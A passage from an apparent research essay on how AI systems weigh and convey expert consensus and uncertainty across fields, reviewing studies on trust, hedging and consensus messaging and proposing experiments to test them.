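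Models also have trouble recognizing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly labelled the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They made only 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles, so "not retracted" seems to have been close to their default answer. None of them could search online, where a retraction notice is usually easy to find.

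### Testing trust that experts have earned

None of these experiments shows whether a model gives economists, climate scientists, nutrition researchers and doctors the trust that each group has earned. Usually, a sentence in the prompt described the experts and stated how reliable they were. A model may partly know real experts' records from its training, and it might use a record learned from thousands of documents better than a percentage it has just read.

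To test whether a model gives experts the right weight, researchers could collect questions from all four fields that nobody can answer yet, such as whether output will fall next year or whether a diet trial will find a benefit. They would ask the model for a probability, show it what the experts think, and ask again. They could then compare the change in log-odds with the change that the experts' past accuracy justifies.

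The data from An and colleagues already show how much a forecast should change a model's estimate of the chance of a recession. If the model starts from the base rate, a warning in April of the year before should raise its log-odds by about 1.5, and a warning in October of the year itself should raise them by about 3.3. An April forecast of growth should barely change them.

Dividing the actual change in trust by the justified change gives a score that can be compared across fields. When the stated accuracy was raised from 5% to 95%, Qwen scored about 0.25 and Gemma about 0.07. A model that scored close to 1 for both climate science and economics would be treating the two fields alike, even if it ended up far more confident about the climate. A model that scored 1.5 for climate science and 0.5 for economics would be favouring climate scientists more than their record supports.

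The main obstacle to a test is that there have been only 13 warnings in April in more than two decades, so waiting for new ones would take far too long. Researchers could instead use old forecasts with the country and year hidden, although a model might still recognise some of the recessions.

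## How deference and openness about doubt affect users' trust

An assistant that gave nutrition researchers less weight than climate scientists would still need a way to tell users. Someone who hears that the evidence on diet is weak might trust the assistant less, trust nutrition researchers less, or stop acting on advice from either. Some loss of trust would be justified if, for example, a user had treated every nutrition answer as certain when only 60% were right.

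*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question AI answers, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on how accurate the advice is. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about diet, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a user acts on 54 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones. The assistant then starts admitting doubts, and the user acts on only 60 answers. If 36 of those are right and 24 are wrong, the user has become equally warier of right and wrong answers, giving up 18 good ones to avoid 12 bad ones. If 50 are right and 10 are wrong, the user has given up 4 good answers and avoided 26 bad ones. A survey asking how much people trust the assistant might give the same result in both cases.

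### Telling people what experts agree on

Most experiments on expert consensus report a standardised effect, *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means the average person who saw a message scored higher than about 71% of those who didn't. For an effect of 0.12, the figure is about 55%.

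*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Its main results were that reading once that scientists agree had a moderate effect on how much agreement people perceived and a small effect on whether they believed the scientists' claim.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found much the same among 10,527 people. Some of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

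| Outcome | 43 experiments | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the scientific claim | 0.12 | 0.06 (climate change is real), 0.10 (humans cause it) |
| Worry about climate change | – | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | – | 0.02 |

The effects on belief could be small even if people listen to experts. Before reading the message, participants in the 27 countries thought on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed. That is already strong agreement, so learning that the figure is 97% shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Support for public action also depends on what people value and what they think a policy will cost.

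The consensus message corrected people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists more when they had little trust in those scientists, apparently because their estimates started lower. It may also have worked slightly better among people on the political right. An assistant therefore has no reason to play down the consensus when a user sounds sceptical. However, the participants came from convenience samples, and 68% had a university degree.

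Other results on support for policy are more positive. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) reports that consensus messages increase support for public action on climate change. In the model it tests, a more accurate estimate of the consensus changes beliefs and feelings, which then change support. An effect that passes through several small steps could easily be too small to detect after one message.

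Studies conflict on whether telling people about medical consensus increases support for vaccines or uptake. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a consensus message raised support by 0.44 standard deviations, but the control group had only 43 people. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages raised perceived consensus by about ten percentage points but did not increase support for vaccination. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* reports that a consensus message increased the number of people who got a COVID-19 vaccine in a large Czech field study.

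The effect of simply stating a consensus is also easy to undo. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When they then read a misleading message that disputed the consensus, the gain fell to half a point. A general warning about such misinformation preserved about six points of the gain, and a detailed warning preserved about 13. Users will meet counterclaims elsewhere, so it helps if an assistant explains what is wrong with the best-known ones.

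### Admitting uncertainty

People lose less trust in a figure when its uncertainty is given as a numerical range than when it is described in words. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge.

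Across four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the people behind it by 0.03. Verbal hedges lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. The team also surveyed 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reported a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people.

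Readers may be right to react more strongly to a verbal hedge than to a numerical range. A range shows how wrong the number could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the uncertainty, it made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may keep some of their trust in a number given with a range only because they don't take in how wide the range is.

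Averages also hide disagreement between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

An unemployment range describes measurement error, whereas admitting that a field has a weak record means saying that its evidence is poor. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, came closer to testing the effect of such an admission. They rewrote a persuasive official message about COVID-19 vaccines as a balanced one that included side effects, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Unvaccinated British adults trusted the two versions about equally (5.28 out of seven for the persuasive version and 5.39 for the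 balanced one) and were as likely to say they would get vaccinated after reading either. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more.

When the text was about nuclear power, readers again trusted the balanced version more, but the persuasive version produced more support for nuclear power. A company that judged its assistant by how many users it persuaded to accept the experts' view might therefore choose the wording that users trusted less.

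### When experts change their advice

Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in science in some contexts. Playing down uncertainty raised support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested whether warning people that advice may change protects trust in health authorities. They reminded 1,399 Americans either of COVID-19 advice that had stayed the same or of advice that had changed, such as mask advice. Some participants first read a 98-word explanation that recommendations change as evidence improves. The table gives participants' average ratings of public health authorities' trustworthiness, out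 of seven.

| | Reminded of stable advice | Reminded of changed advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Warning first | 4.98 | 5.08 |

The warning prevented the loss of trust when advice had changed, but ratings were a little lower with it when the advice hadn't changed. On these averages, a warning raises expected trust only if the chance of a change is above 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.28), or about 40%. For ratings of expertise, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 62%.

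In the Cochrane reviews described earlier, 7% of high-certainty results and 35% of low-certainty results changed after an update. Attaching the warning to every medical answer would therefore probably reduce trust somewhat overall. But trust isn't the only goal, and a user choosing a diet would want to know that a finding has a 35% chance of changing. When the chance is 7%, the warning would mostly make users doubt a finding that won't change.

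Two other experiments support admitting doubt early. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious official statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and concluded that communicating uncertainty at the start protects against a loss of trust when the finding changes. Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in two stages in December 2020 and found that admitting uncertainty about COVID-19 vaccines did little harm at the first stage. They advise governments to admit such uncertainty.

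The same seems to hold when the adviser is a machine. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people initially trusted an artificial agent about equally whether or not it stated its uncertainty. After it gave bad advice, they trusted it more if it had stated its uncertainty. The experiment was small and used a team task where the error quickly became obvious, whereas a user who gets poor dietary advice may never find out.

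### What users infer from an assistant's wording

Users can't see a model's internal confidence, so they judge it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

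The researchers calculated the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers considerably more accurately. The models tested are old, but there is little reason to think people have since become less swayed by fluent explanations.

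People got better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. A user who reads "I am not sure" has reason to doubt an answer but isn't given a better one. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved both accuracy and trust. Users may benefit more when they already know something about the subject or can check another source.

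How an assistant displays uncertainty also affects users' trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares displays that mark uncertainty for each word, for each relationship the answer describes, or for the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more. Marking relationships made people less confident in their final answers, but they also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

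Models don't hedge reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. In one of these studies, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient asking about a stent might therefore get less information about risk than a calm one.

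### Giving the reasons

This research on wording leaves out the content of the answer, which may matter more. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they removed possible causes one at a time. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, when it aimed to inform rather than persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation.

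Only one change made a large difference. Belief fell much less when the AI tried to persuade people that the theory was false without giving evidence or arguments. People seem to have responded more to the reasons than to the AI's authority. An assistant that says only "experts agree" leaves out the evidence and arguments, which worked best here. However, conspiracy theories are an easy case because the evidence against them is usually strong, and an honest assistant has fewer decisive facts to offer about diet.

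In one trial, chatbots were no better than government health materials at raising parents' intention to vaccinate their child against HPV. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents to the materials, one of two chatbots that encouraged vaccination, or nothing. Compared with nothing, the materials raised intention by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot with the usual long replies by 0.48, and the one with short conversational replies by 0.33.

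After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, while the materials still had a modest one. None of them increased the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child. The trial suggests that a single persuasive conversation is a poor test of the effects of using an assistant for months, but it doesn't show that parents distrusted the chatbots.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people believe misinformation less but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

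### Whether doubt about one field spreads to others

If an assistant tells a user that much dietary advice rests on weak evidence, the user might conclude that scientists in general are unreliable, and refuse a vaccine. In that case, candour about nutrition could do more harm than overconfidence would.

Some evidence suggests that doubt about disputed claims can spread to other claims in the same field. Gretton and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Nagler and colleagues in which people who reported seeing more conflicting nutrition information were more confused about nutrition. Confusion predicted a backlash, such as believing that scientists don't know which foods are good for you. Both confusion and backlash predicted weaker intentions to exercise and to eat fruit and vegetables, even though the case for eating vegetables doesn't depend on the disputes over butter. These are correlations,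 and people who already distrusted scientists may have noticed or remembered more conflicts.

The experiments on numerical uncertainty are more reassuring. In two of them, van der Bles and colleagues found that expressing doubt about one figure had no significant effect on trust in government statistics in general or in the journalists who report them. But giving a range around one unemployment figure is a much milder admission than telling someone that a field often gets things wrong.

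It would also be reasonable for some doubt to spread from one field to another. Healthier people's choices distorted studies of hormone therapy as well as studies of diet, so a user who learns about this problem in nutrition should also be more careful about medical advice based on observational studies. The assistant can point out that this concern doesn't extend to results from large randomised trials. If it says "Nobody has tested this diet in a long trial" rather than "nutrition science is unreliable", it gives the user a reason to doubt particular claims without dismissing a whole profession.

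Hiding weakness in a consensus can also spread distrust. Parents who were confidently told to keep peanuts from their babies, and later learned that this had probably caused allergies, had a reason to doubt the next confident instruction. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that consensus messages shape how people see climate scientists as well as climate change. An assistant that overstates a consensus therefore risks the experts' reputation as well as its own.

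### Whether one assistant narrows opinion

An assistant that repeats one consensus to a very large number of people may also leave too few of them looking for mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people work with a mistaken guideline, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of noticing the problem in a given year. The chance that at least one of them notices that year is about 86%. If confident answers from an assistant lead 90% of them to stop looking, the chance falls to about 18%.

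Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study tended to follow the models, matching their answers on 82% of the multiple-choice questions even though the models were right only about half the time. But most participants knew little about the subjects, so following was sensible. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the models on the same questions. This much agreement would be more worrying among specialists.

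If experts consult the same assistant, their agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, 20 researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 count as about ten independent experts. If using the same assistant raised that correlation to 0.3, they would count as about three. If the assistant then deferred to their consensus, it would partly be deferring to its own earlier answers.

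One reply is that textbooks, medical schools and national guidelines already spread a single view, and their mistakes can last for decades. An old leaflet may stay in a waiting room for years, whereas a company can correct an assistant everywhere at once, though only after somebody has found the mistake.

An assistant can state a consensus and still help people challenge it by explaining what the claim rests on and which result would overturn it. It is uncertain whether enough users would follow these leads, since the displays of uncertainty so readily reduced checking.

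### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose a user who eats bacon every day asks whether giving it up would reduce their risk of bowel cancer. An assistant might answer in any of these ways (the figures in the last one are invented):

- **Flat:** "Yes. Experts agree that processed meat causes bowel cancer, so you should stop eating it."
- **Vague:** "Possibly. Some researchers think processed meat may increase the risk, but nutrition science is uncertain and the advice often changes."
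- **Specific:** "Probably, by a small amount. Cancer researchers broadly agree that processed meat can cause bowel cancer. Of 1,000 people who eat it daily, about 60 get the disease at some point. If they all stopped, it might be 50, or anywhere from 45 to 58. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because it comes from comparing people who chose their own diets."

The flat answer would probably inspire the most confidence at first. It reports the expert agreement correctly, but it omits the size of the risk and gives the user a recommendation without accounting for how much they like bacon. If a later study halved the estimated effect, the user might feel misled even though the original claim was still true.

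The vague answer uses the kind of wording that reduced trust most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, and much of the resulting loss of trust would be undeserved. "Some researchers think" makes broad agreement sound like a minority opinion, which is a form of false balance. The last clause is a criticism of the whole field, so it is also the wording most likely to cause a backlash against sound advice about vegetables.

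The specific answer fits the evidence best. It gives a range to show doubt about the size of the effect, and a reason that the user can apply to other claims. The range describes the risk itself, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's rule about percentages for a model's own confidence.

The main drawback of the specific answer is that it is much longer than the others, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident. Links to studies might not fix this, because *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer poorly. Nobody has compared these three answers directly, so users could trust the specific one more than it deserves.

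### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how much an assistant deferred to different fields and then followed its users over time. The closest is *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, in which people read that scientific agreement about either climate change or genetically modified food was high or low. Each participant read at most one such statement, and no assistant was involved.

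A better experiment would randomly assign people to use one of three assistants for a year. The first would sound equally confident about expert consensus in climate science, economics, nutrition and medicine. The second would match its confidence to the track record and evidence behind each claim, and the third would hedge everything equally. Some forecasts would fail and some guidelines would change during the year, so researchers could see how users of each assistant reacted.

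The researchers could test whether changes in trust spread between fields by giving half the users nutrition answers that admit doubt and the other half confident ones, while keeping every answer about vaccines the same. Any difference between the groups in trust in vaccine researchers would then come from the nutrition answers.

The study would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of consensus messages on belief, requires roughly 1,570 people per group. With three groups, about 4,700 people would have to finish the study. Sehgal and colleagues had answers from only 69% of the parents in their study after 45 days, and at that rate the researchers would have to start with about 6,800 people. Over a year, a larger share would probably drop out.

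The main result should be how well users tell good answers from bad ones, which the researchers could measure as the share of right answers that users act on minus the share of wrong answers they act on. In the example of 100 answers about diet, the user who became warier of every answer acted on 60% of both the right and the wrong ones and would score zero, the same as before the assistant admitted any doubt. The user who learned which answers to doubt acted on 83% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, and would score 58 points.
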